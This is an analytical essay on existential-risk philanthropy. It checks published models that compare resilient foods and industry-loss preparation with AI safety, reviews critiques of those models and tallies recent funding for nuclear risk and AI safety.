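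Sandberg's model avoids the survey's problems but relies on one person's judgement. Bates describes it as a survey with a single respondent and suspects that Sandberg had seen the other results before choosing his inputs. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) reply in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* that he had not seen the survey model's inputs. That answers the suspicion of copying, but Bates's point about the single respondent stands. An expert on existential risk is not necessarily the best judge of what agricultural research costs, and the authors could have asked an agricultural economist.

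### The estimate for AI safety

The AI safety side of the comparison adapts a 2017 model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project. The model draws on work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey and estimates how much one additional researcher would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The estimate of existential risk from AI is a weighted average of two figures. The first multiplies a 16% chance of any existential catastrophe in the next 100 years by the 26% of that risk the authors attribute to AI, which gives about 4%. The second is a direct estimate of 8%. The authors give the first twice as much weight, because splitting the question in two forces more thought, and the average is about 5.4%.

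In the model, about 500 people are working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive. Doubling the amount of work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes, an average of 0.006% for each of 500 additional researchers. Under logarithmic returns, the first additional researcher would avert 1/ln 2, or about 1.4, times that average.

One new researcher is also expected to bring others into the field, for an eventual gain of 2.3 people. The authors point out that the additional people would need salaries too, so this step may flatter AI safety. Finally, a whole career costs $6 million. Putting the steps together gives

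5.4% × (3% / 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 / $6 million ≈ 1.75 × 10⁻¹² per dollar

or about 17.5 basis points per billion.

Denkenberger and colleagues call this the return "at the $3 billion margin", a sum equal to 500 careers at $6 million each. They considered $3 billion conservative because donors and companies had already pledged more than $1 billion. These inputs predate today's AI field. The most capable system the paper mentions is GPT-3, and the paper takes its figure for annual AI safety funding, about $10 million, from a 2017 article. A donor comparing the fields now would need current inputs.

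### The published ratios

The table compares each dollar for resilient foods with the next dollar for AI safety. "Confidence" is the share of simulated cases in which resilient foods did more good.

| Resilient-food dollar | Survey model: ratio | Survey model: confidence | Sandberg's model: ratio | Sandberg's model: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-millionth | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |
| Average | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
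| Now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |

The confidence figures in the first and last rows match the abstract of the version Denkenberger and colleagues published in the *International Journal of Disaster Risk Reduction*. Some figures in the preprint's abstract are slightly higher, such as 86% instead of 84%.

Sandberg's model gives lower ratios but higher confidence because his ranges are narrower. A few simulated cases with enormous benefits can pull up a ratio of means, while the confidence figure only counts how often resilient foods win. The authors therefore consider the confidence figures more robust. Bates warns, however, that counting wins can favour a poor option whose effects are very uncertain.

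Based on these results, the authors recommend spending most of the $100 million within a few years. A nuclear war could start at any time, and people who already know how to turn plant fibre into sugar for biofuel could quickly move to food research. AI safety funding was $10 million a year, so this would have meant spending more on resilient foods than on AI safety in the near term.

In *Evaluation 3* of the same paper, Janzwood (2023) worries that policymakers may mistake a figure like 84% for a frequency measured in trials, and suggests adding a verbal scale such as "high confidence". Scott Janzwood is a political scientist who disclosed that he is a friend and former colleague of Sandberg. ALLFED's own summary leaves out the doubts about the model. It describes the finding of Denkenberger and colleagues as "a confidence of at least 84%" and concludes that resilient foods should be a top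 priority.

### Do the figures fit together?

The calculations that follow use the published inputs but do not appear in the paper.

According to the paper's text, the next dollar for resilient foods does about 5 times as much good as the average dollar in the survey model and 3 times as much in Sandberg's. But the results table implies 20 and 10 times. The table is right, at least if returns are logarithmic. The first dollar is then worth about 18 times the average if spending rises from $1 million to $81 million, and about 11 times if it rises to $41 million. The factor of 5 may come from mistakenly comparing the average dollar with the last one, since the average dollar is worth about 5 times as much.

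Multiplying out the mean inputs gives a larger discrepancy. The average return on resilient foods comes to 275 times the return on AI safety in the survey model and 76 times in Sandberg's, whereas the published ratios are 20 and 10. Multiplying means does not reproduce a simulation exactly, but gaps of 14 and 8 times are too large to ignore.

The problem is probably in the AI safety estimates, because the food estimates are consistent with their inputs. The paper separately reports that being prepared a year sooner would save 0.2% of long-term value in the survey model and 0.008% in Sandberg's, close to the 0.19% and 0.007% that the mean inputs give. For the published ratios to hold as well, the mean return on AI safety would have to be between about 130 and 240 basis points per billion. That is above the paper's 95th percentile of 100, so a handful of extreme cases must be pulling up the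 mean.

The number of future AI safety researchers could produce such cases. Unlike most inputs, it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a 90% chance of falling between 90 and 1,000. This distribution also gives a 2.4% chance of a negative number of researchers. In 32,000 draws, about seven would fall between zero and one. The model divides by this number, so if the number drawn is 0.1, the next person to join appears to do 5,000 times as much good as in a field of 500.

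Dividing by a normally distributed number inflates the mean, but usually not by enough to explain the gap. If the simulation discarded every draw below one researcher, the mean return would be about 1.7 times what it is with exactly 500 researchers. Explaining the whole gap would take an extraordinarily small draw. A single draw of a thousandth of a researcher, for instance, would multiply the mean by about 16.

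The authors ran the model in two different programs and found that the results agreed within sampling error, which is evidence against an unusual random sample as the explanation. In the earlier version, users had to update the ratios by hand whenever they changed an input, and somebody may have missed an update. Only rerunning the 2022 model could show whether that happened.

Correcting the AI mean would favor resilient foods even more. It would affect the confidence figures less, because a few extreme cases hardly change how often each option comes out ahead. Treating the published ranges as lognormal gives confidence levels within about five percentage points of the published ones, mostly a little higher.

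Another check weakens the case for resilient foods. Sandberg estimates that ALLFED's work so far, which cost less than $1 million, would prevent 0.4% of the long-term loss from a nuclear war, and that a further $40 million would prevent 20%. On a logarithmic curve, the first of those further millions would prevent about 3.7%, nine times as much as the million before it, even though such a curve assumes that each million achieves less than the last.

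If the next million instead achieved only what the previous one did, the ratio of 100 would fall to about 8. The survey answers do not have this problem, because they imply that the first million would prevent 4% of the loss, and the curve gives nearly 5% for the next.

The figures of 400 and 100 also depend on counting less than $1 million as already spent. Denkenberger and colleagues mention in a footnote that companies may have spent tens of millions of dollars developing mushrooms and gas-fed bacteria for their own purposes, work that a catastrophe programme would otherwise have to pay for. If $30 million is counted as already spent, the survey model's figure falls from 400 to about 45. Denkenberger and colleagues reply that the most urgent steps, such as planning how to tell national leaders about resilient foods in a crisis, cost very little and have not been taken.

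### What would reverse the ranking?

The authors tested their result by setting inputs to the unfavourable ends of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead of the next dollar for resilient foods. In the survey model this took three changes:

- a 0.0048% annual chance of nuclear war
- a loss of only 0.005% of the future from a 10% shortfall
- preparation that prevents 3% of the loss from a war

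Together, these three changes brought the survey model's ratio down from 400 to 0.22. Sandberg's ranges are narrower, so each change lowers the ratio less, and it took five changes to bring his model's ratio to 0.44. But if the AI return is calculated from the mean inputs, the survey model's three changes would still leave resilient foods ahead by about 3 to 1.

Bates argues that the test hides much of the uncertainty. Nobody can be sure that the true risk of nuclear war lies within the assumed range, and he thinks that one badly misjudged input could reverse the conclusion. For the survey model he overstates this a little, since about 60% of the benefit comes from the smaller food shortfalls and would remain even if the chance of a full-scale nuclear war were zero.

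Nearly all the benefit in Sandberg's model comes from nuclear war, so Bates's point is stronger there. The test also examined only the next dollar, where resilient foods have their largest lead over AI safety. For the average dollar in Sandberg's model, lowering the annual chance of war to 0.018%, the value used in the test, is enough by itself to erase the lead. It cuts the published ratio from 10 to about 0.5.

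The authors never varied the AI inputs, because the Oxford project had already examined their uncertainty. But the ranking for the last resilient-food dollar depends heavily on those inputs. If doubling the work on AI safety averted 18% of the bad outcomes instead of 3%, the last resilient-food dollar would only tie with AI safety in the survey model. In Sandberg's model, they would tie at 12%. The paper's range for this input is 0.1% to 10%, so 12% is just above it, and a donor who is optimistic about AI safety research could easily believe that figure.

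Cost could also reverse the ranking. Bates calls it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. He can't find any allowance for spreading the knowledge or supplying raw materials, and the model seems to assume that food distribution survives the war. Denkenberger and colleagues reply that their figure covers only the work done before a catastrophe, and that this work would make feeding people afterwards cheaper than relying on stored food. They agree that the figure is probably too low and say they have since raised it.

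How much this matters depends on whether a donor is considering the average, last or next dollar. On the published ratios, the average dollar spent on resilient foods would be as cost-effective as one spent on AI safety if the same results cost $1.6 billion in the survey model, or $400 million in Sandberg's. For the last dollar, the corresponding costs are roughly $360 million and $125 million. But under the logarithmic curve, the return on the next dollar would fall by only a little more than a third if the programme cost ten times as much.

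Bates objects to the curve for a different reason. As he reads the study, the money pays for an invention, so spending achieves nothing until somebody has invented the food. He was surprised that the authors had not tried other curves. They answer that research, planning and pilot plants are separate steps, and that cheap early research can raise the chance of success. Their answer is convincing for research and planning, which make up much of the programme, but a pilot plant still has to be paid for in full.

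He also criticises the study for not discounting future costs and benefits, as economists normally do, and says that discounting could reverse the conclusion. The authors agree that this deserves study. Discounting would weaken the case for both fields, since most of the value they are meant to protect lies far in the future. It would probably weaken the case for AI safety more, because in the model AI risk extends over 100 years, while food preparation stays useful for only 20 or 75. Resilient foods also did better on the cost of saving people alive today.

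In *Evaluation 2*, Anca Hanea (2023), a probabilist who specialises in expert judgement, asks why the authors tested the model's inputs but not its structure. She questions the assumption that nuclear and AI risks are independent. In their reply, the authors list several ways the two risks could interact, including the use of AI in nuclear command systems and the destruction of chip factories in a war, but say that modelling them was beyond the paper's scope.

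### Could a food plan make nuclear war worse?

A government that expected people everywhere to survive a nuclear winter might fear nuclear war less and take more risks, an effect economists call moral hazard. The authors doubt that leaders deciding whether to launch would think much about hunger in countries that were not targets. They take more seriously the possibility that governments would keep larger arsenals.

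They estimate the size of the moral hazard from what happened in the 1980s. Studies of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war from hundreds of millions to billions, and Mikhail Gorbachev later gave these studies as one reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal. Arsenals shrank by about 20% while the Cold War was still on. The potential damage fell less, perhaps by 10%, because the least important targets would have been dropped first. So a tenfold rise in expected deaths, which they count as about 1,000%, came with a 10% fall in potential damage. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives 0.01, so they expect moral hazard to cancel about 1% of the benefit of preparing.

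Denkenberger used 4% to allow for error. Sandberg used 0.4%, because the Soviet Union was also running out of money and might have cut its arsenal anyway. For the smaller food shortfalls, Denkenberger used 2% and Sandberg used 0.04%, since a food plan does not affect the chance of a volcanic eruption or drought.

Simple percentages work badly for a change as large as tenfold. If equal proportional changes in expected deaths have equal effects on arsenals, a plan that prevented 30% of the harm would increase their damage potential by about 1.6%. That would cancel nearly 4% of the plan's benefit, which is close to Denkenberger's figure.

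Moral hazard would have to be far stronger to make preparation useless. A plan that prevents 30% of the harm does good overall unless it raises the expected damage from war by more than 43%. For a plan that prevents 20%, the limit is 25%. Both limits are well above the 10% change that the paper attributes to the nuclear winter studies. But that history covers only one episode and only the size of arsenals, so it can't show whether being able to feed its population would make a government more willing to risk war.

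### Compared with doing nothing

The paper was the first that The Unjournal evaluated, according to david_reinstein (2023) in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*. The three reviewers disagreed about its overall quality, with Hanea giving it 80 out of 100, Janzwood 65 and Bates 40, although Janzwood did not consider himself qualified to rate the methods. Bates thought the paper's subject was more important than almost anything he expected to review in future. His main complaint was that it compares resilient foods with AI safety instead of comparing each with doing nothing.

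He means, first, that a ratio can't show whether an intervention is good in itself. A mediocre case for resilient foods would look excellent beside a very poor case for AI safety, and if both did harm, the less harmful one would still rank higher. Denkenberger and colleagues consider net harm unlikely in either field and see no reason to expect more of it in one than in the other. Bates replies that this may be enough to rank the two, but it doesn't show that a donor should fund either.

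In response, Denkenberger and colleagues point out that the paper does plot the return on each field separately. They also offer an outside benchmark, an estimate that Open Philanthropy's marginal spending removes 0.05 basis points of existential risk per billion dollars. They put the median return on $100 million for resilient foods at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, which they convert to 500 basis points per billion, or 10,000 times the benchmark. The conversion is wrong, because 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar is 2,000 basis points per billion. The 500 figure is closer to the middle of the paper's published range, so the mistake may be in the 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

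Either figure is far above the benchmark. The study's estimate for AI safety is too, at 17.5 basis points per billion, or 350 times the benchmark. By that standard, a low estimate for AI safety does not explain why resilient foods came out ahead. But the benchmark can't show that either estimate is accurate, since both rely on the same kind of guesswork.

The second part of the complaint is that resilient foods might be developed without donors. In the study, resilient foods would help poor people who can no longer afford ordinary food in a 10% shortfall. They could do this only if they were cheaper than ordinary food at crisis prices, and whoever could produce them would then make a great deal of money. Bates asks why investors would not develop them anyway. If they did, a donation would achieve little. This would apply to nuclear war as well, because preparation for the two catastrophes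 overlaps so much.

The authors' published response does not address this directly, but the paper says that companies making protein from gas and sugar from plant fibre are not preparing for global catastrophes, and would probably not pay to plan how their factories could switch to feeding people. That is plausible, because at a 3% annual chance an investor would wait 33 years on average for the shortage, and a government might well cap prices when it came. But since these companies are building factories anyway, some of the preparation will happen without donors.

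Based on the published ratios, the average dollar donated to resilient foods would do more good than one given to AI safety unless investors supplied at least about 95% of the benefit in the survey model, or 90% in Sandberg's. For the last dollar donated, the thresholds are about 83% and 75%.

Bates concludes that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this paper alone. The authors say they never meant to suggest such a shift, and that they wanted the comparison to attract new money to resilient foods.

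## Do other nuclear and catastrophe interventions give the same result?

Before they led the 2022 study of resilient foods, Denkenberger and Sandberg worked with colleagues on *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (2019), which estimated the value of preparing for a world without electricity and compared it with AI safety. An extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyber attack or a pandemic that kept people from work could cause such a loss of electricity. So could nuclear weapons exploded at high altitude, because each one sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can disable the grid across part of a continent. Modern farming depends on industry for fertiliser and transport, and the world stores only a few months of food.

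The plan would cost $30–50 million. About $5 million would buy a backup radio network of ten large shortwave stations and 4,000 small receivers. The network would put 80% of the world's population within a day's journey of instructions for tasks such as making hand tools and hitching animals to cars. The rest of the money would pay for government planning and for testing the instructions.

Protecting the grid itself would be better but costs far more. Protection against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses alone would cost roughly $100 billion worldwide. Even if this spending prevented every loss in the study's more pessimistic model for 25 years, it would save only about 11 basis points of long-term value per billion dollars, compared with 17.5 for AI safety using the 2022 inputs.

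The method, which the researchers used again in 2022, assumes logarithmic returns and evaluates AI safety at the $3 billion margin. One model combines Denkenberger's inputs with poll results from a 2018 effective altruism conference, and the other uses inputs Sandberg chose.

| Input (mean) | Poll model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of near-total loss of industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
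| Share of the future lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 40% | 3% |
| Annual chance of losing a tenth of industry | 3% | 0.4% |
| Share of the future lost | 13% | 0.4% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 12% | 5% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Cost of preparing | $30 million | $50 million |

The results compare each dollar of the programme with the next dollar for AI safety.

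| Dollar for industry preparation | Poll model: ratio | Poll model: confidence | Sandberg's model: ratio | Sandberg's model: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |
| Average | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Now | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |

In both models, the next dollar for industry preparation comes out well ahead of the next dollar for AI safety, but the models give conflicting results for the whole programme. The paper presents 50% to 88% as the confidence in spending about $40 million, but those figures are for the last dollar. The range for the average dollar is 76% to 95%.

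The percentages also make industry preparation look better than it is in Sandberg's results. The last dollar spent on it beats AI safety in half the simulated cases, but on average does only a twentieth as much good. A donor who wants the greatest expected benefit should compare the averages and stop funding industry preparation long before $50 million.

### Winning the next dollar but not the larger budget

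Under logarithmic returns, the ratio is inversely proportional to the money already spent. The researchers count less than $100,000 of past spending on industry preparation, mostly volunteers' time. Starting from $100,000, the ratio falls from 20 to 1 at about $2 million in Sandberg's model, and from 5,000 to 1 at about $500 million in the poll model. Beyond those points, the next dollar should go to AI safety.

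AI safety's total is $3 billion in both models, so at the point where the two fields tie, it has received 6 times as much money as industry preparation in the poll model and 1,500 times as much in Sandberg's. Industry preparation can therefore deserve the next dollar even if AI safety deserves the larger budget. Denkenberger and colleagues consider AI safety more important and think it should get more money in total.

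The first dollar's lead depends heavily on the $100,000 estimate of past spending. The researchers say that organic farmers, and a project called Open Source Ecology that publishes blueprints for essential machines, may have done tens of millions of dollars' worth of relevant work. If $10 million of that counts as past spending and the programme's total benefit stays the same, the ratio for the next dollar drops from 5,000 to about 200 in the poll model, and from 20 to about 0.6 in Sandberg's, where AI safety then comes out ahead. The researchers reply that some very cheap steps remain undone, such as collecting instructions for hand tools and giving them to a few governments and radio owners. That is a good argument for those steps, but they would need very little money.

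The poll is weak evidence too. The audience had just heard a presentation on the subject and answered by choosing a range. Half chose the top range, 10% to 100% of the future lost, which the researchers recorded as about 30%. The researchers didn't ask the audience about losing a tenth of industry, so they used the 13% from their survey on food shortfalls. With the mean inputs, this smaller catastrophe accounts for about 70% of the poll model's benefit.

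The two studies share lead authors, a method and an AI model adapted from the same Oxford project, so their agreement about the next dollar is not independent confirmation. Their rankings of the two kinds of preparation also differ. Preparing for a loss of industry is about ten times as cost-effective as resilient foods in the first model, but about a tenth as cost-effective in Sandberg's.

### How the food estimate changed before 2022

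The food research first compared resilient foods with the best existing ways to save lives. *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2016) found that they cost far less per life saved. The comparison with AI safety came later, and its results rose with each version.

In 2018, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* estimated that spending on these foods was 3 times as cost-effective as spending on AI safety for the 100-millionth dollar, 15 times for the average dollar and 300 times for the next dollar. Denkenberger describes these ratios as about ten times higher than his 2017 results, which implies earlier ratios of roughly 0.3, 1.5 and 30. By 2022 the survey model's ratios were 6, 20 and 400.

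He attributes most of the tenfold rise to a broader definition of lasting harm. The 2017 version counted only a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. The 2018 version added the chance that a traumatised world would become totalitarian or suffer another catastrophe later, and the chance that advanced AI would lock in the worse values survivors had adopted. Without any new evidence about crops or the cost of a pilot plant, this change alone would have moved the last dollar from well behind AI safety to somewhat ahead of it.

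Confidence for that last dollar was about 60% in 2018. For the next dollar, it was about 95% in the summary and about 90% in the results section.

### Two outside estimates

Marie Buhl's 2022 *Speedrun* for Rethink Priorities gives a much less favourable estimate. Buhl, a researcher who described herself as a junior generalist, spent about 10 hours on it, then another 5 to 10 after ALLFED commented. She considered a hypothetical series of pilots, costing $10–100 million, that would test how fast producers could scale up foods such as seaweed or leaf protein. The pilots would help mainly by persuading governments to adopt good food plans.

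Her calculation starts with a 0.18% chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century. She gives the pilots a 15–60% chance of leading to strong plans, which would remove 5–30% of the risk from nuclear winter. She calls both ranges "just my intuition". The resulting cost is about $260 million per basis point of existential risk removed, with a range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. Her simulation's results varied so much between runs that she ran it 11 times and took the median.

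This estimate can be compared with one for AI safety because both use the same unit. In a comment on Elliot Olds's 2026 post *Introducing Impact List*, an ALLFED researcher gives the 2022 study's median for AI safety as $2.5 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk, or $250 million per basis point. The researcher is almost certainly Denkenberger, since he refers to the published studies as his own calculations. Buhl's pilots and AI safety therefore have the same median cost per basis point.

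Their averages are also close. Multiplying the middle of each of her ranges gives about 1.2 basis points for $55 million, or 21 per billion dollars, compared with 17.5 for AI safety. Her headline figure of $260 million works out to only 3.8 per billion, probably because it is a median and the 0.18% reflects some much higher possibilities.

Buhl calculated that ALLFED's estimates were about 100 times as optimistic as hers. Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how much lasting damage a nuclear war would do. She was also two to five times less optimistic about what this kind of project could achieve, and she left out smaller food shortfalls. She thought the pilots were probably worth funding, but rated them about ten times less cost-effective than developing better protective equipment for pandemics.

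CEARCH, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, studied policy advocacy rather than pilots, looking at campaigns to get governments to prepare for nuclear and volcanic winters. It found that, in health benefits, this advocacy was about 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's recommended charities. Denkenberger converts this to about $170 per life, using GiveWell's figure of $5,000 per life. He notes that this is close to Impact List's figure for AI safety, which is $137 per life over the next 100 years.

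The two figures are based on different definitions of a life. Impact List counts a life as 80 years of healthy living, while Denkenberger says GiveWell counts saving a life as roughly 30 to 37 healthy years. AI safety costs about $1.70 per healthy year and advocacy about $5, so AI safety costs about a third as much. CEARCH's result can't show which option does more to reduce existential risk, because it measures health benefits and leaves out the long-term future. Denkenberger thinks CEARCH underrates advocacy, partly because it treats nuclear war as a much smaller risk than volcanic eruptions.

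### Is the next donation worth more or less than Buhl's pilots?

Olds wanted a separate estimate for ALLFED but had no time to make one. In July 2026 he asked two AI models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable, to do it, with what he calls minimal prompting. Their first analysis started from CEARCH's result and covered only the near term. Denkenberger replied that it had missed outside evaluations of ALLFED's long-term impact, including Buhl's, and Olds said he would feed in the suggestions when he had time. A later analysis starts from Buhl's estimate but assumes that a donation to a resilient-food organisation removes only a third as much risk per dollar as her pilots would. It notes that she worked quickly and modelled a large hypothetical project, not a donation made now. For broader preparedness work, such as planning across several hazards, it assumes half the return of a resilient-food donation.

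Denkenberger objected that ALLFED has received little money, so the next dollar should achieve more than the average Buhl estimated. He added that ALLFED now plans cheaper pilots with a similar effect, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions.

Whether AI safety ranks higher depends on how this disagreement is resolved. If the return were a third of Buhl's estimate, the cost would be $780 million per basis point, about three times the 2022 median for AI safety and more than six times Impact List's own AI safety figure of $120 million. If instead the field had already received $10 million and returns were logarithmic, the first dollar of a $55 million programme would do about three times as much good as the average dollar. The cost would be just under $90 million per basis point, less than either figure for AI safety.

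Denkenberger has the better argument about how returns change with spending. The large size of Buhl's project is a reason to raise the estimate for a small donation. Her short working time is a reason for caution, but the factor of three is a guess. Olds also acknowledges that his site does not distinguish average from marginal returns, so readers can't treat its figures for other causes as estimates of the next dollar.

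The result also depends on what the next dollar funds, which may not be a pilot. In *ALLFED emergency appeal* (2025), Denkenberger asked for $800,000 to sustain the team, continue policy research and move pilots forward. ALLFED says elsewhere that it has scoped out the technology for feeding everyone even in some of the most extreme scenarios, but policy and economic pathways still need work. A donation that pays for policy staff is closer to the advocacy CEARCH studied than to Buhl's pilots.

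According to the first AI-written analysis, the published marginal estimates are also out of date because ALLFED has spent more since, and Denkenberger agrees. If total spending on resilient foods has grown tenfold since the 2022 count, the ratios for the next dollar fall from 400 and 100 to 40 and 10. They would return to 400 and 100 only if expected total spending on AI safety had also grown tenfold, from $3 billion to $30 billion.

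He overstates the studies when he replies that they also tested spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" and still found it more cost-effective than AI safety. The resilient-food programme cost about $100 million and the industry programme $30–50 million, and in Sandberg's model of the industry programme, the average dollar did only a fifth as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety.

Denkenberger also argues that other changes since 2021 roughly cancel out. AI safety will receive far more than $3 billion, which lowers its marginal return, and he thinks the annual risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics have risen. But advanced AI may arrive sooner, and if it ended those other risks, preparation would be useful for fewer years. This is his judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. In the same discussion he says that outside analyses put ALLFED "closer to on par with AI Safety",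 which is much closer to Buhl's figures than a ratio of 400 is.

### Preventing a nuclear war

The 2018 and 2019 studies both call preventing a nuclear war the best outcome, but leave it out as "not neglected" because the field receives billions of dollars a year. This is a poor reason, since resilient foods are themselves a neglected response to a well-funded problem, and some kinds of prevention may be neglected too.

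The expected loss from full-scale nuclear war each year is

chance of first use × chance that it escalates to full-scale war × share of the future lost

Crisis communication, such as a direct line between leaders, could stop a false alarm from leading to a launch. It could also help stop a war after the first explosion, which is the purpose of work on limiting escalation. Arms control reduces the damage if war comes, since fewer warheads would burn fewer cities. But it could raise or lower the chance of war, because a smaller arsenal might make an accident less likely and a surprise attack more tempting.

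At 17.5 basis points per billion dollars, $10 million for AI safety removes 0.175 basis points. The table uses the estimates above to show how much a $10 million prevention grant would have to cut the annual risk of full-scale war, for 20 years, to do as much good. The last column makes the same comparison with the average dollar for food preparation, using each source's own inputs.

| Source of the risk estimate | Expected loss per year, in basis points | Cut needed to match AI safety | Cut needed to match food preparation |
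|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey model | 25 | 0.035% | 10% |
| Sandberg's 2022 model | 3.5 | 0.25% | 19% |
| Buhl | 0.23 | 4% | 5% |

With the survey model's inputs, prevention matches AI safety if $10 million lowers the risk of war by about one part in 3,000. With Buhl's inputs, the same $10 million must lower it by one part in 26. These are thresholds, not estimates of what a real grant would achieve.

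Estimating that is harder for prevention than for food. A food pilot produces a measurable output, such as tonnes of seaweed per month, even if its effect on the long-term future remains a guess. A project that brings Russian and American officials together might produce an agreement, but its value depends on how different officials behave in a crisis years later. Researchers also cannot check the result against the historical record, because it would take tens of thousands of years of data to detect a cut in the annual chance of war from 0.6% to 0.54%.

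A donor's contribution is also hard to separate from everyone else's. Governments sign the treaties and operate the hotlines, and they might have done so without the research or advocacy the donor funded. An analyst would have to estimate how much sooner or more often governments acted because of the grant, and there is very little evidence for making that estimate.

The 2022 study roughly estimates that the nuclear winter research of the 1980s reduced potential damage by 10%. With the survey model's inputs, a 10% reduction lasting 20 years is worth about 50 basis points. If the research had cost $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have been about as cost-effective as the average dollar for resilient foods.

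A new grant is unlikely to do as well, because governments already know about nuclear winter. The calculation is also based on a well-known success. An estimate of the average return on such work would have to include the cost of all the research and advocacy that did not persuade any government.

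## How much has been spent on each field, and which money counts?

The 2022 comparison of resilient foods with AI safety used totals of less than $1 million already spent on resilient foods and $3 billion expected for AI safety. Both are now out of date. Most of the money for nuclear risk comes from governments, and people disagree about whether a donor should count it. Annual spending is anywhere from $35 million to more than $60 billion, depending on which money is counted.

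### Nuclear risk: donors and governments

Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, according to Alexandra Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022). About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest funders. Toma led an association of peace and security funders and wants more donors to enter the field, but the $47 million figure comes from the association's grants data.

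Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* gives a higher figure for MacArthur's grants, around $20 million a year from 2015. The foundation had aimed to end the production and stockpiling of material for nuclear weapons, but its managing director for nuclear work, Valerie Chang, said the evidence "did not offer a line of sight" to that goal. MacArthur announced in late 2020 that it would leave the field, set aside a last $30 million, and stopped funding in 2023.

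Estimates of what remains differ. Toma expected Longview Philanthropy's new nuclear programme, at about $10 million a year, to replace most of the loss, leaving $42 million. According to a Founders Pledge report cited in 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, giving fell from around $50 million to around $35 million.

Carnegie Corporation (2025) has since organised a consortium of nuclear funders that pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years. The first round awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, out of nearly 500 applications (Carnegie Corporation, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). A second round offers $50,000 to $1 million per project, with decisions expected in late autumn or winter 2026 (Global Challenges Foundation, *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*).

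Some of this money appears in two announcements. On the day of the consortium's announcement, Carnegie Corporation (2026) also announced 20 nuclear grants worth $8.2 million. Eight of them, worth about $3 million, are Carnegie's share of the consortium's awards. Counting those eight only once brings the combined total to about $10.7 million, rather than $13.6 million.

The budgets of nuclear organisations can also overstate spending on nuclear risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) spent $23.2 million in 2025, according to its *Meeting the Moment* (2026), but only $6.8 million of that went to its two programmes on nuclear policy and nuclear materials. Another $4.8 million went to biosecurity and $0.9 million to AI and other emerging technology, with most of the rest going to communications, management and fundraising. Carnegie is one of NTI's donors, so adding NTI's budget to the foundations'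 grants would count some dollars twice.

Government budgets are far larger. Toma cites $63.4 billion a year for the United States alone, but describes governments as investing heavily in weapons. 80,000 Hours tries to separate out the spending that reduces risk. The US agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile spends $19.8 billion of its roughly $25 billion budget on modernising weapons and about $2.5 billion on non-proliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism.

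80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend roughly $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. The US and international budgets it lists for this work total less than $4 billion. The guess also allows for other agencies and countries, but 80,000 Hours has little information about China and Russia. Most of the $10 billion is meant to keep weapons away from terrorists and new nuclear states, and little of it to prevent a large war between existing nuclear powers. 80,000 Hours therefore counts it as only $1 billion of quality-adjusted spending, which weights each dollar by how well it serves the goal compared with a dollar aimed directly at it. Both figures are very rough.

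### AI safety: a budget that tripled in a year

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, with their grants in 2025 and expected grants for 2026. Manifund is a small funder that runs a public grants platform. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates, and the totals below are simple sums of its entries.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
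| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion | The 2026 figure covers all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly recommends grants to other donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Also funds animal welfare and democracy work |
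| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million | A target, with over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | $29 million comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Some pass on money from the funders above |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

Double counting is a fairly small problem here. The overlaps with published amounts, such as Moskovitz's $29 million and Coefficient's support for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, total roughly $50 million for 2026.

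Coefficient's $1 billion is a bigger source of uncertainty. By November 2026 its public database listed $287 million of grants for the year from the two funds that cover AI and general catastrophic risk. The database omits at least one large grant, $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. If Coefficient's AI grants came to only $500 million, the total for all funders would be $1.35 billion, still more than twice the 2025 figure.

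Manifund also runs Trace, a database that lists $3.5 billion of AI safety funding given since 2007. If its figures are roughly right, more than half of the money donors have ever given to AI safety came in 2025 and 2026.

Trace tracks grants, so it is a poor measure of what AI companies spend on their own safety research. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, Vasco Grilo (2024) first estimated worldwide AI safety spending in 2023 at $79.8 million, then raised the estimate to $114 million to include companies. The difference implies that companies spent about $34 million, but that figure is now three years old. More recently, Nvidia has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

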